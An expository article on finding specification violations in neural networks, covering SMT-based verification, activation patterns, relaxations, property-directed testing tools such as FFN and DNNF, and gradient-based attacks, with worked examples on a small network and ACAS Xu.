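# Finding Specification Violations in Neural Networks with SMT, DPLL(T) and Neuron Stability

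## Networks, specifications and counterexamples

Neural network verification applies formal methods, the mathematical checking of hardware and software, to machine learning. The aim is to determine whether a trained network behaves as it should on every input in some region, including untested ones. This matters most for networks intended for aircraft, cars or medical equipment, because a network that does well on its training data can still go wrong when an input changes slightly. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. Falsification means finding an input in the set whose output breaks the condition, and certification means proving that no such input exists.

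### The network

Most of the work concerns feed-forward networks, which compute their output layer by layer. Each neuron in a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up, and adds a constant, the bias. The resulting sum is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), so that a positive sum goes through unchanged and anything else becomes 0. A neuron is active when its pre-activation is positive and inactive otherwise. (Authors differ over where to put zero itself. It makes no difference to the output, which is 0 either way.)

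In matrix form, with h₀ for the input, layer k computes

zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ and hₖ = max(zₖ, 0).

The output layer usually applies no ReLU to its weighted sum. Training sets the weights and biases, which a verifier then treats as constants.

A network small enough to work through by hand comes from Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced a verifier named NeuralSAT:

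- x3 = ReLU(−0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1)
- x4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1

The network has inputs x1 ∈ [−1, 1] and x2 ∈ [−2, 2], hidden neurons x3 and x4, and output x5. At the input (1, 2), the pre-activations are 1.5 and 2, so both neurons are active and x5 = −0.5. At (−1, 2), the pre-activations are 2.5 and 0, so only x3 is active and x5 = −3.5.

### One question behind both tasks

A specification requires that, for every input, if the input condition holds, then the output condition holds. For the small network, specification A, which comes from the NeuralSAT paper, requires x5 ≤ 0 for every input in the box just given. It is true. Specification B, which is not from the paper, requires x5 ≤ −0.75 on the same box. It is false, and the input (1, 2) is a counterexample because it lies in the box and gives x5 = −0.5.

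To break a specification, an input has to meet the input condition while its output fails the output condition. So falsification and certification come down to the same question, namely whether some x and y make all of this true at once:

y = N(x) AND input condition on x AND NOT output condition on y

If this formula has a solution, x is a counterexample; otherwise, the specification holds. A solver that can handle the formula, such as a general-purpose SMT solver, returns sat when a solution exists, unsat when none does, and unknown when it cannot decide. The names are easy to get backwards because sat means the specification is violated.

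It often helps to express a specification as one number, the margin, which is positive exactly when the output violates the condition. The margin is x5 for specification A and x5 + 0.75 for specification B. If an output condition has several parts that must all hold, its margin is the largest of the parts' margins, because violating any one part violates the whole condition.

### Sound, complete, and the trouble with testing

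A verifier is sound if it returns sat only when a counterexample exists and unsat only when none exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns one of those two answers. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns unknown is sound. Completeness requires more computation, as the arithmetic below will show.

The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, penalizes wrong answers heavily. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a tool earned 10 points for correctly reporting whether a specification held or was violated, scored nothing for answering "unknown" or timing out, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

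Testing fits into this scheme in a lopsided way. A tester who runs the network on an input and sees the output condition fail has settled the matter, at least up to rounding. A tester who has run a million inputs and seen no failure has settled nothing, because the box contains infinitely many others, and the honest answer is still unknown. Specification B shows how this happens even in two dimensions. Its counterexamples fill a small triangle in the corner at (1, 2), with x1 above 5/6 and x2 above 1.5. That triangle covers 1/192 of the box. A hundred inputs drawn uniformly at random all miss it about 59% of the time, and the tester is then looking at a hundred passes, exactly as with specification A, which is true. (Trying the corners of the box would have worked at once here. It is not a method one can rely on, since the worst input need not be at a corner and the number of corners doubles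 with every extra input.)

### What people specify

The best-known test case in the field is a set of neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues horizontal turning advice. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) described the networks in *Reluplex* and checked them with a solver of the same name. The developers of ACAS Xu had worked with a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified avionics, and they explored replacing it with networks that need less than 3 megabytes.

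The prototype consists of 45 networks. The table's input has seven dimensions, and the developers cut two of them, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, into discrete steps, with one network for each combination. That leaves five inputs per network:

- the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- the angle to the intruder
- the intruder's heading
- the speed of the aircraft itself
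- the intruder's speed

Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total, and five outputs that score the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The selected advisory is the one with the lowest score.

The safety rules for these networks translate directly into conditions on their inputs and outputs. One rule requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Another forbids the network from advising "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. A third, which applies to a single network, requires it to advise a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Earlier certification efforts for the collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million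 simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argue that these cannot rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points.

A specification can itself be wrong. One ACAS Xu specification stated that clear of conflict should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and slow. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples on 35 networks, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. A network that last advised a turn may keep doing so even when the intruder is distant. A counterexample proves that the network violates the specification, but someone must still decide which of the two to change. Another specification allowed only clear of conflict or a continued weak left turn. Its counterexample confirmed a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table, which simulations had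 also found, and the plan was to retrain the network.

The other common kind of specification is local robustness. Given an input x with a known label and a small number δ, it requires every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate to get the same label as x. The input condition is a box around x. The output condition is that the known label's score is higher than every other label's score, so its negation is a disjunction, which is true when at least one other label has an equal or higher score.

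Specifying local robustness requires no knowledge of the network's subject, such as aircraft, which probably explains part of its popularity. However, each specification covers only the neighbourhood of one point. On one ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues tried five values of δ at each of five points. At one point, the solver found counterexamples for δ of 0.05 and above and proved that none exist for 0.025 and below, so the largest safe δ there lies between those two values. Other points stayed robust at 0.1, the largest value tried.

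A global version compares two copies of the network on any two inputs that are close together. This doubles the number of neurons and removes the restriction to a small region. Katz and colleagues could prove the global version only for small networks.

### How the question reaches a tool

Verification tools have largely settled on two file formats. An ONNX file holds the network in a form that software can also run. A VNN-LIB file holds the conditions on the network's inputs and outputs, in a syntax borrowed from SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers.

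A VNN-LIB file describes the conditions for a counterexample and leaves the specification implicit. For specification B, it would assert that the first input lies between −1 and 1, that the second lies between −2 and 2, and that the output is *greater* than −0.75. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the person writing the file has to do this negation by hand. Someone who forgets to negate the output condition and asserts x5 ≤ −0.75 gets the answer sat, with an input that satisfies the specification.

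Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that VNN-LIB 1.0 had no formal syntax, so solvers adopted incompatible variants, and that it allowed only one network per file, which makes it awkward to compare two copies of a network. Users also had no way to specify a number type. Many solvers reason about exact real numbers while the deployed network runs in rounded floating-point arithmetic, so a computed answer can be numerically wrong. Daggitt (2025) announced version 2.0 in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. The new version adds a formal grammar, several networks per query and explicit number types.

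### Linear pieces

Verification would be much easier without the ReLUs. A network of weighted sums alone is a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant), and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that the standard verification questions then become linear programs. A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, and commercial solvers handle very large ones. The simplex method, the classic algorithm, moves from corner to corner of the region that the inequalities describe.

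ReLU breaks this, though only mildly. Once it is known which neurons are active, every ReLU becomes either "output equals input" or "output equals 0", and the network is affine again. The list of which neurons are active and which inactive is the activation pattern. The small network has two hidden neurons and so four possible patterns:

| Active neurons | Where in the box | x5 | Largest x5 there |
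|---|---|---|---|
| x3 and x4 | x1 + x2 > 1 | 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 3 | −0.5, at (1, 2) |
| x3 only | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x2 > x1 − 2 | 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 − 2 | approaches −1 near x2 = x1 − 2 |
| neither | x2 ≤ x1 − 2 | −1 | −1 |
| x4 only | nowhere | – | – |

The formulas come from substitution. For instance, when both neurons are active, x5 = −(−0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1) + (x1 + x2 − 1) − 1, which simplifies to the entry in the first row. The last pattern is impossible because x3 is inactive only if x2 ≤ x1 − 2, and x4 is active only if x2 > 1 − x1. Both conditions can hold only when x1 is greater than 1.5, but x1 is at most 1 in the box.

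So the true maximum of x5 is −0.5, which settles specification A (no output exceeds 0) and specification B (some output exceeds −0.75). Each row of the table took one linear program. Solving a linear program for every pattern and comparing the results is already a sound and complete verification method.

### Why that does not scale

Each neuron can in principle be active or inactive independently of the others, so n neurons give up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* that realistic image networks can have tens of thousands of neurons.

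Many of these patterns never occur, as in the small network above. When a network has few inputs, the boundaries between active and inactive neurons can divide the input space into only a limited number of pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on this number that grows like n^((ℓ−1)d), where d is the number of inputs, ℓ − 1 the number of hidden layers and n the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer. If the 300 ACAS Xu neurons are divided evenly over the six layers, the expression comes to 50³⁰, or roughly 10⁵¹, ignoring constant factors. This is far below 10⁹⁰ but still too large to be of practical help.

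A cleverer algorithm probably can't avoid the enumeration in every case, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" always has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete questions are the hardest ones in it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them, and most computer scientists believe that there is none. Certification means proving that the answer is "no", and no one expects every "no" to have a short proof.

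Katz and colleagues gave the first proof by translating from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that make a list of three-part clauses true. Inputs between 0 and 1 stand for false and true. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) acts as an "or", since it equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The sum of these expressions over all m clauses reaches m exactly when every clause is true.

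But inputs are real numbers, so three inputs of 1/3 also produce a 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found that the original construction did not fully prevent such fractional solutions, and repaired it. They also closed a gap in the other half of the proof, which had assumed that a counterexample can always be written briefly. They guess the activation pattern, which is short, instead of the input. A linear program then finds the input, and standard results on linear programs guarantee that it does not need too many digits.

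Sälzer and Lange show that verification remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the result for such networks to any full-dimensional input region with a single threshold on the output. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) proves that the hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights. It persists when random noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) is added to every weight and bias. In his construction, the gap between a safe and an unsafe network grows in proportion to the number of clauses, and the noise is almost always too weak to close it. If an exact verifier ran in polynomial expected time on all such noisy networks, every problem in NP would have an efficient randomised algorithm, which hardly anyone expects.

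These are worst-case results, and Soltanalian states that his theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The results do explain why practical verifiers put so much effort into avoiding patterns.

### Bounds that cover many patterns at once

The usual way to avoid enumerating activation patterns is to reason about a relaxation, a simpler object that includes everything the network can do and possibly more. If the relaxation contains no violation, neither does the network.

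The version that takes the least computation uses interval bounds, which come from propagating the range of each input through the network one operation at a time. In the small network, the pre-activation of x3 lies between −0.5 and 2.5, and that of x4 between −4 and 2. After the ReLUs, x3 lies in [0, 2.5] and x4 in [0, 2], so x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1 lies in [−3.5, 1]. The lower end is exact, since (−1, 2) attains it. The upper end is far too high because it requires x3 = 0 and x4 = 2 at the same input, and x4 reaches 2 only at (1, 2), where x3 is 1.5. Interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons depending on the same x1 and x2, and the resulting upper bound of 1 leaves specification A undecided.

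The triangle relaxation keeps track of that dependence. Suppose that a neuron's pre-activation z is known to lie between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it. The graph of ReLU over that range is a flat segment followed by a rising one, and the smallest convex region that contains both is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three linear inequalities on the neuron's output y describe it:

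- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

If the range of z lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is stable, so ReLU is linear on that range and needs no triangle relaxation. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) built a similar linear approximation of the whole network and added it to the solver's constraints. All the inequalities are linear, so a single linear program covers every activation pattern.

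For the small network, the upper edges of the triangles are x3 ≤ (5/6)(z3 + 0.5) and x4 ≤ (z4 + 4)/3, where z3 and z4 are the pre-activations. The maximum of x5 under these constraints is exactly 0, so one linear program proves specification A, though with no margin, without checking individual patterns.

For specification B, the relaxed maximum of 0 lies above −0.75, so the relaxation does not rule out a violation. The linear program gives (1, −1) as a candidate input, but the real network outputs −1 there, which satisfies the specification. The relaxation allowed x4 to be 1 at that input, where its true value is 0. The bound alone does not show whether a real violation exists elsewhere or the triangles are too loose.

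One option is to split on x4, treating "x4 inactive" and "x4 active" as separate problems. In each, an exact line replaces the triangle for x4. In the inactive case, x5 cannot exceed −1. In the active case, the linear program returns −0.5 at the input (1, 2), and this time the network computes the same value.

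## Property-directed testing: deriving the search from the specification

The case split settled specification B, but running the network on the right input would have settled it too. Running a small network takes well under a millisecond, so a tester can try tens of thousands of inputs, and the main problem is choosing which ones. In property-directed testing, the specification guides that choice. The method uses only the network's outputs, with no derivatives or bounds, so it works for any activation function. Like all testing, it can show that a network violates a specification but can't prove that the network satisfies it.

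### Building the margin

A search learns little from a bare pass or fail, because a near miss looks the same as an easy pass. The margin separates the two, and one can build it mechanically from the output condition:

- For o1 ≤ o2, the margin is o1 − o2. For o1 ≤ c, with c a constant, it is o1 − c.
- For "P and Q", it is the larger of the margins of P and Q.
- For "P or Q", it is the smaller of the two, because both parts have to fail.
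- For "not P", it is minus the margin of P.

These rules amount to negating the condition. Negation flips every inequality and exchanges "and" with "or". Take the ACAS Xu specification that clear of conflict should never be the worst-scoring advisory, which the literature calls property 2. With COC for the score of clear of conflict, and WL, WR, SL and SR for the weak and strong turns, its output condition is

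COC < WL or COC < WR or COC < SL or COC < SR.

The negation is that COC is at least as large as each of the other four scores. So the margin is the smallest of the four differences (COC − WL, COC − WR and so on), which equals COC minus the highest of the other scores. If COC is 3 and the others are 1, 2, 5 and 0, the margin is −2.

Property 7 requires that neither strong turn ever gets the lowest score. Its formula is more complicated, joining three "and" pairs with "or". The rules produce a minimum of three maxima, which simplifies to the lowest of COC, WL and WR minus the lower of SL and SR. This difference is positive exactly when a strong turn scores lower than all three alternatives.

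Property 2 uses strict inequalities, so an exact tie for the highest score violates it even though the margin is 0. For properties like this, a tool has to treat a margin of 0 as a violation.

### How far blind sampling gets

The 1/192 chance that a uniform sample violates specification B follows from a short calculation. Both hidden neurons have to be active, so a violation means 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 3 > −0.75, or

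3x1 + x2 > 4.5.

Within the box, this leaves a right triangle at the corner (1, 2) with legs of 1/6 and 1/2 and an area of 1/24. The box has an area of 8, so the triangle covers 1/192 of it. A tester needs 192 samples on average to hit the triangle, and 574 for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

That is not a problem with two inputs. But if the counterexamples occupy a tenth of each input's range, they make up one part in 100,000 of the box with five inputs, as in ACAS Xu. Each further input makes that fraction ten times smaller.

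### FFN: sample, rank, shrink

Das and Mohalik (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, written with Ray and Banerjee, present a tool named FFN that narrows the box as it goes. It adapts RACOS (randomized coordinate shrinking), a general-purpose optimiser that needs no derivatives. The search goes as follows:

1. Choose one output and a direction from the form of the specification. For o1 ≤ o2, FFN maximises o1. For o1 ≥ o2, it minimises o1. If the same output stands on the left of several such inequalities, FFN uses that one.
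2. Draw samples uniformly from the current box, 30 for each input of the network, and run the network on them. If a sample violates the specification, report it and stop.
3. Add the best sample from earlier rounds and rank them all by the chosen output. The k best are the positive samples and the rest are the negative ones.
4. Pick one input and one positive sample at random. If a negative sample has a lower value of that input than the positive one, raise the input's lower bound to a random point between the two values. If it has a higher value, bring the upper bound down in the same way.
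5. Repeat from step 2 in the smaller box. Give up when time runs out or when every interval is narrower than a preset width, 10⁻⁶ in the experiments.

The test in step 2 uses the complete specification. The choice in step 1 only affects where FFN searches, so a poor choice can make it miss a counterexample but not report a false one.

On specification B, FFN would maximise x5, which is the same as maximising the margin. Suppose the first samples include (0.5, 1), (−0.5, −1) and (0.8, 1.8), with outputs −1.75, −1.75 and −0.9, so the third is the best. If FFN then picks x2 for shrinking, it uses these samples to raise the lower bound of x2 to somewhere between 1 and 1.8, say 1.4. The triangle of counterexamples lies entirely above this bound, so the chance that a sample is a counterexample rises from 1/192 to about 1/29. If a later round narrows x1 to [0.7, 1], the chance rises to nearly 1/4.

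The search can also fail, even on this network. Near the corner (1, −2), neither neuron is active and x5 is −1, higher than in most of the box. This flat patch covers 1/16 of the box, while the region where x5 exceeds −1 covers only 1/48. With 60 samples in the first round, there is a 28% chance that none of them lands in the better region, in which case the best sample is almost always on the flat patch. With k = 1, shrinking the range of x2 towards that sample almost certainly excludes every counterexample from the rest of that search. To remedy this, the experiments restarted any search that ended without a counterexample, using a new random seed each time, until the time limit.

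### When the chosen output is the wrong guide

A restart does not help if step 1 moves the search in the wrong direction. Consider a network with one input x in [0, 1] and two outputs, o1 = x and o2 = 2x − 0.01, and the specification o1 ≤ o2. A violation requires x > 2x − 0.01, which means x < 0.01. FFN maximises o1, which drives x towards 1, away from every counterexample. The first round of 30 uniform samples still has a 26% chance of finding a violation. After that, the lower bound on x rises, usually excluding the interval [0, 0.01) that contains all the counterexamples.

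The margin o1 − o2 equals 0.01 − x. It grows as x falls, so the same sampling and shrinking would close in on the counterexamples. Minimising o2 would also have worked, as Das and Mohalik mention, but the form of "o1 ≤ o2" doesn't determine which of the two to prefer. They call the rule a heuristic. Optimising the margin seems the better default because it needs only a subtraction and perhaps a minimum or maximum.

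For some specifications, such as ACAS Xu property 1, the rule's objective matches the margin. Property 1 bounds COC by a constant, so maximising COC maximises the margin. For property 2, the rule maximises COC but ignores the other four scores, which COC must exceed to violate the property. The paper is inconsistent about property 7, where FFN maximises SR in the text but minimises it in the table of objectives. Minimising makes more sense because a violation requires a strong turn to have the lowest score.

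### FFN on ACAS Xu

Das and Mohalik tested FFN on the 45 ACAS Xu networks with ten properties. They ran each instance (one property on one network) 100 times on a laptop processor, with a 60-second limit. The networks have five inputs, so each round used 150 samples. Das and Mohalik compared FFN's times with those of two verifiers that can also certify properties. One, nnenum, comes from *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* by Bak, Tran and colleagues, and propagates whole sets of inputs through a network exactly. The other, Neurify, had been the fastest at finding counterexamples in an earlier comparison.

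The table shows selected cases, including all those where a verifier was faster. The two numbers in a network's name stand for the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

| Property | Network | FFN (s) | Samples | nnenum (s) | Neurify (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2_9 | 0.5 | 2,012 | 50 | 6 |
| 2 | 4_9 | 0.6 | 2,650 | 27 | 55 |
| 2 | 3_7 | 0.9 | 3,075 | 2 | timeout |
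| 2 | 1_6 | 19 | 69,740 | 29 | 33 |
| 2 | 1_2 | 8 | 35,872 | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 3_4 | 0.2 | 874 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4_1 | 0.2 | 986 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 2_9 | 5 | 22,643 | 0.1 | 6 |

On property 2 and network 2_9, FFN was about 100 times faster than nnenum and 12 times faster than Neurify. Neurify was the fastest by a small margin on networks 3_4 and 4_1. nnenum was eight times faster on network 1_2 and fifty times faster on property 8.

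These figures overstate FFN's performance in two ways. The timing tables include only instances that FFN falsified in more than 90 of the 100 runs, and the averages leave out the runs that failed. Property 7 is missing from the tables because of the 90-run threshold. FFN found a counterexample to it on network 1_9, but evidently in too few runs to qualify.

The sample counts also make it unclear how much directing the search helped. For properties 3 and 4, FFN needed only one sample on each of the three violated networks, so the first random input already violated the property. On 19 of the 36 networks listed for property 2, FFN used fewer than 150 samples, the size of one round, so many of those runs must have ended before any shrinking took place. Das and Mohalik did not compare FFN with uniform sampling, which would probably have done as well on these easy instances. Shrinking should matter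 more in the few cases that took thousands of samples.

FFN took an average of 4.5 hours to run all 450 combinations of property and network, or 36 seconds each. Presumably it spent most of this time on specifications it could not falsify, for which its result is "unknown". Das and Mohalik therefore suggest running FFN first, then using a verifier on the specifications it could not falsify.

### A count that does not add up

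Das and Mohalik report that both nnenum and FFN found violations of property 2 on 43 of the 45 networks. They also report violations on three networks each for properties 3 and 4, and on one network each for properties 7 and 8. That makes 51 violated instances, but the NeuralSAT paper reports 47 for the whole ACAS Xu benchmark.

The choice of instances does not seem to be the cause, because Das and Mohalik selected the same instances for their comparison as the standard benchmark. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), that benchmark checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances.

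The 43 is more likely a mistake. FFN's timing table has exactly 43 rows, but they cover all the properties, and only 36 of them belong to property 2. If the total of 47 is right, subtracting the eight violations of the other properties leaves 39 for property 2. Three of those 39, together with property 7, would then be the four instances that did not meet the 90% threshold, which would explain the difference between 43 and 47. Nothing in the paper confirms this reading.

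### Turning any specification into a robustness problem

FFN has its own search procedure. Another approach is to rewrite the specification so that existing search programs can handle it. Many such programs, called adversarial attacks, exist for local robustness. They look for a small change to an input that changes the network's classification, usually by following the derivative of a quantity such as the margin. Without this rewriting, they can't handle a specification about, for example, the relation between two outputs.

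*Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) removed that restriction with a tool named DNNF. The paper's running example is DroNet, a network that steers a small drone. It takes a 200-by-200-pixel image and outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision. The specification requires the angle to stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead whenever the collision probability is at most 0.1.

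DNNF first negates the specification and writes the result in disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives each made of inequalities joined by "and". DroNet has two alternatives:

- collision probability ≤ 0.1 and angle > 5
- collision probability ≤ 0.1 and angle < −5

Each alternative becomes a separate problem, and a solution to any one of them violates the specification. DNNF then adds layers at both ends of the network. The front layer maps inputs between 0 and 1 to the original box. For specification B it would compute x1 = 2u1 − 1 and x2 = 4u2 − 2. DNNF also copies the input past the original network to the end, so that an inequality can involve inputs as well as outputs.

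The layers at the end turn the network into a classifier with the classes "no violation" and "violation". They contain one ReLU neuron per inequality, which outputs the amount by which the inequality fails, or 0 if it holds. The first output is the sum of these amounts, and the second is always 0. The network counts as predicting "violation" when the first output is no larger than the second, which happens only when every inequality holds. On specification B, the single neuron computes ReLU(−0.75 − x5), which is 0.15 at the input (0.8, 1.8) and 0 at the counterexample (1, 2).

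Each new specification requires the classifier to predict "no violation" everywhere on the unit cube. This has the form of a robustness specification, and Shriver and colleagues prove that the original specification holds exactly when all the new ones do. The proof relies on floating-point numbers because it replaces a strict inequality "< b" with "≤ b′", where b′ is the largest representable number below b. There is no largest real number below b.

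The sum of shortfalls is similar to the margin, but it reflects a change in any unmet condition, while the margin is a minimum and depends only on the worst one. If DroNet gives a collision probability of 0.3 and an angle of −2 degrees, the shortfalls for the second alternative are 0.2 and 3, so their sum is 3.2 and the margin is −3. Changing the image so that the probability drops to 0.2 improves the sum to 3.1 but leaves the margin at −3. Both measures depend on the choice of units, and in both a steering angle in degrees outweighs a probability. Rescaling either output changes the path of the search but not the counterexamples.

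The list of alternatives can be long. Property 7 expands mechanically into eight, although two would be enough, one for each strong turn. In the literature that Shriver and colleagues surveyed, the method completely covered 16 of 17 benchmarks, and the exception involved behaviour over time. Their implementation is narrower because it accepts only boxes as input regions. *DNNV* (2021) describes a framework that does the same kind of translation for verifiers, many of which also accept only one form of specification.

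### What the reduction made possible

Shriver and colleagues compared five adversarial attacks and TensorFuzz, which mutates inputs at random, with four verifiers, allowing an hour per problem. On ACAS Xu, the verifiers did well and Neurify was often faster than the attacks, but the attacks and TensorFuzz together found three violations that the verifiers missed.

The gap between the attacks and the verifiers widened with network size. One benchmark applied 50 specifications to each of two driving networks, with 10,277 and 82,669 neurons. Of the verifiers, only Neurify found any violations. It found 33, all on the smaller network, and ran out of memory on the larger one. The attacks found 82, including those 33, and their median time was 20.2 seconds on the smaller network and 20.7 seconds on the larger. On DroNet, which has over 475,000 neurons, the verifiers could not process the architecture,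 but two of the attacks falsified all ten specifications. Across all benchmarks and search methods, the median time to find a violation was 16 seconds.

TensorFuzz was the most successful of the six on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but found nothing on the driving networks, which have 30,000. Shriver and colleagues suspect that random mutation can't cover so large a space. FFN may have the same problem. Under its rule of 30 samples per input, a single round on a driving network would take 900,000 samples and narrow only one of the 30,000 intervals. Das and Mohalik left image networks to future work. Sampling's good results on ACAS Xu therefore probably depend largely on the small number of inputs.

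### Systems that are not networks

The reduction has since found a use outside neural network verification. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, look for failures in systems such as automatic transmissions and aircraft controllers, which they can only simulate. Their specifications concern behaviour over time, for instance that an aircraft's altitude stays above zero for 15 seconds. The margin extends to such cases by taking a maximum over time as well, and here it is minus the lowest altitude reached. (The literature on these specifications uses the opposite sign and calls the number robustness, which has little to do with local robustness.)

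Their tool, FlexiFal, has two methods. The first trains a neural network on simulated runs to imitate the system, then searches that network for a counterexample using either DNNF with an attack or a verifier such as nnenum. Because the imitation is imperfect, FlexiFal replays each candidate in the simulator. If the system behaves correctly there, the tool excludes that input and searches again.

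The second method trains a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the input, to predict how close a run comes to a violation. FlexiFal picks the branch predicted to come closest, collects the conditions that lead to it, and runs simulations with random inputs that satisfy them. This resembles FFN, which also uses earlier samples to find a promising region and then samples inside it.

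The tree falsified 33 of 37 instances and the network falsified 14. This is partly because the network method does not support 13 of the instances, whose specifications combine time and logic in more complicated ways. It also did worse on the remaining 24, and its reported times exclude training the network, which took up to 4.3 hours. On one transmission instance, however, the tree found nothing, while the network method succeeded in one run out of ten.

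On the hardest navigation instance, where about 0.003% of random runs violate the specification, the tree method succeeded in all ten runs, an attack on the network succeeded in five out of ten, and nnenum timed out. The tree method usually needed more simulations than the tools in a 2024 competition for such systems, but it falsified an aircraft instance and an engine instance that most of those tools could not.

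### Specifications about concepts

All the specifications so far concern numbers that the network already outputs. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) propose searching for violations of rules such as "if the sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". An ordinary traffic-sign network has no output for red or octagonal, but its hidden layers may represent both. They therefore suggest training a small linear classifier for each concept on the values of a hidden layer, without changing the network's weights, and using the classifiers as extra outputs.

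To get a number to optimise, they use fuzzy logic, which extends "and", "or" and "not" to truth values between 0 and 1. "Not a" becomes 1 − a. For "a and b", the options include the minimum and the product, and the choice can matter. Suppose the network gives red and octagonal 0.7 each and stop sign 0.3, and anything above 0.5 counts as true. The network then violates the rule. The minimum gives the violation a value of 0.7, which correctly counts as true, but the product gives it 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, which wrongly counts as false. With the minimum, subtracting 0.5 gives a margin in the sense used above.

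Such a search can expose errors that a standard attack would miss. For the rule "if it is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign", a counterexample may be an image that the network still correctly labels a stop sign but no longer recognizes as octagonal. The error might also be in the added classifier, so someone would have to check.

Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that a rule with concept conditions has no more violating outputs than the plain requirement that the label stay the same. They describe this as a reduced search space and expect it to make attacks more efficient, but they report no experiments. The theorem does not establish this gain, because it shrinks the set of outputs that count as violations and leaves the set of inputs to search as large as before. For uniform sampling, at least, fewer violating outputs means a longer search.

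## Gradient-based attacks and where they fail

Random sampling does badly on networks with thousands of inputs, partly because each sample yields only an output value, without showing which inputs to change. The gradient gives that information, because it lists the derivative of the margin with respect to each input. Standard machine-learning software computes it in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as two or three ordinary runs of the network, whether there are 5 inputs or 30,000. Following the gradient uphill is therefore the usual quick way to look for a counterexample in a large network, although it can fail even on a network with two inputs.

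### The PGD update

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which verifiers generally take from a 2017 paper by Madry and colleagues. With m for the margin and C for the input region, it starts at a random point x₀ in C and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π_C(xₜ + α · sign(∇m(xₜ))).

Here ∇m is the gradient, and sign replaces each derivative by +1, −1 or 0. Each input thus moves by the step size α in whichever direction raises the margin. The projection Π_C then moves the result to the nearest point of C. If the margin is positive there, the attack stops with a counterexample. After a set number of steps without success, it restarts from a new random point. (The literature usually minimises the correct label's lead instead of maximising the margin, hence "descent". It comes to the same thing.)

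A ReLU network is linear while its activation pattern stays the same. If no input may change by more than α, a linear function increases most when every input changes by the full α in the direction given by the sign of its derivative. The sizes of the derivatives are therefore not needed to choose the step.

For a box, the projection only clips each input to its interval. Other shapes may require solving a small optimisation problem at every step. The result must lie exactly inside the region. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the organisers accepted a counterexample only if its input met the input condition with no tolerance.

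### Specification B by hand

Specification B requires x5 ≤ −0.75, and its counterexamples fill a small triangle at the corner (1, 2). Suppose the attack starts at (0, 1.5) with a step size of 0.5. Both neurons are active there, so x5 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 3 = −2.25 and the gradient is (1.5, 0.5). Both derivatives are positive, so the first step adds 0.5 to each input and reaches (0.5, 2), where x5 is −1.25. The second step would reach (1, 2.5), but the projection clips this to (1, 2). The attack succeeds there because x5 is −0.5, which is above the limit of −0.75.

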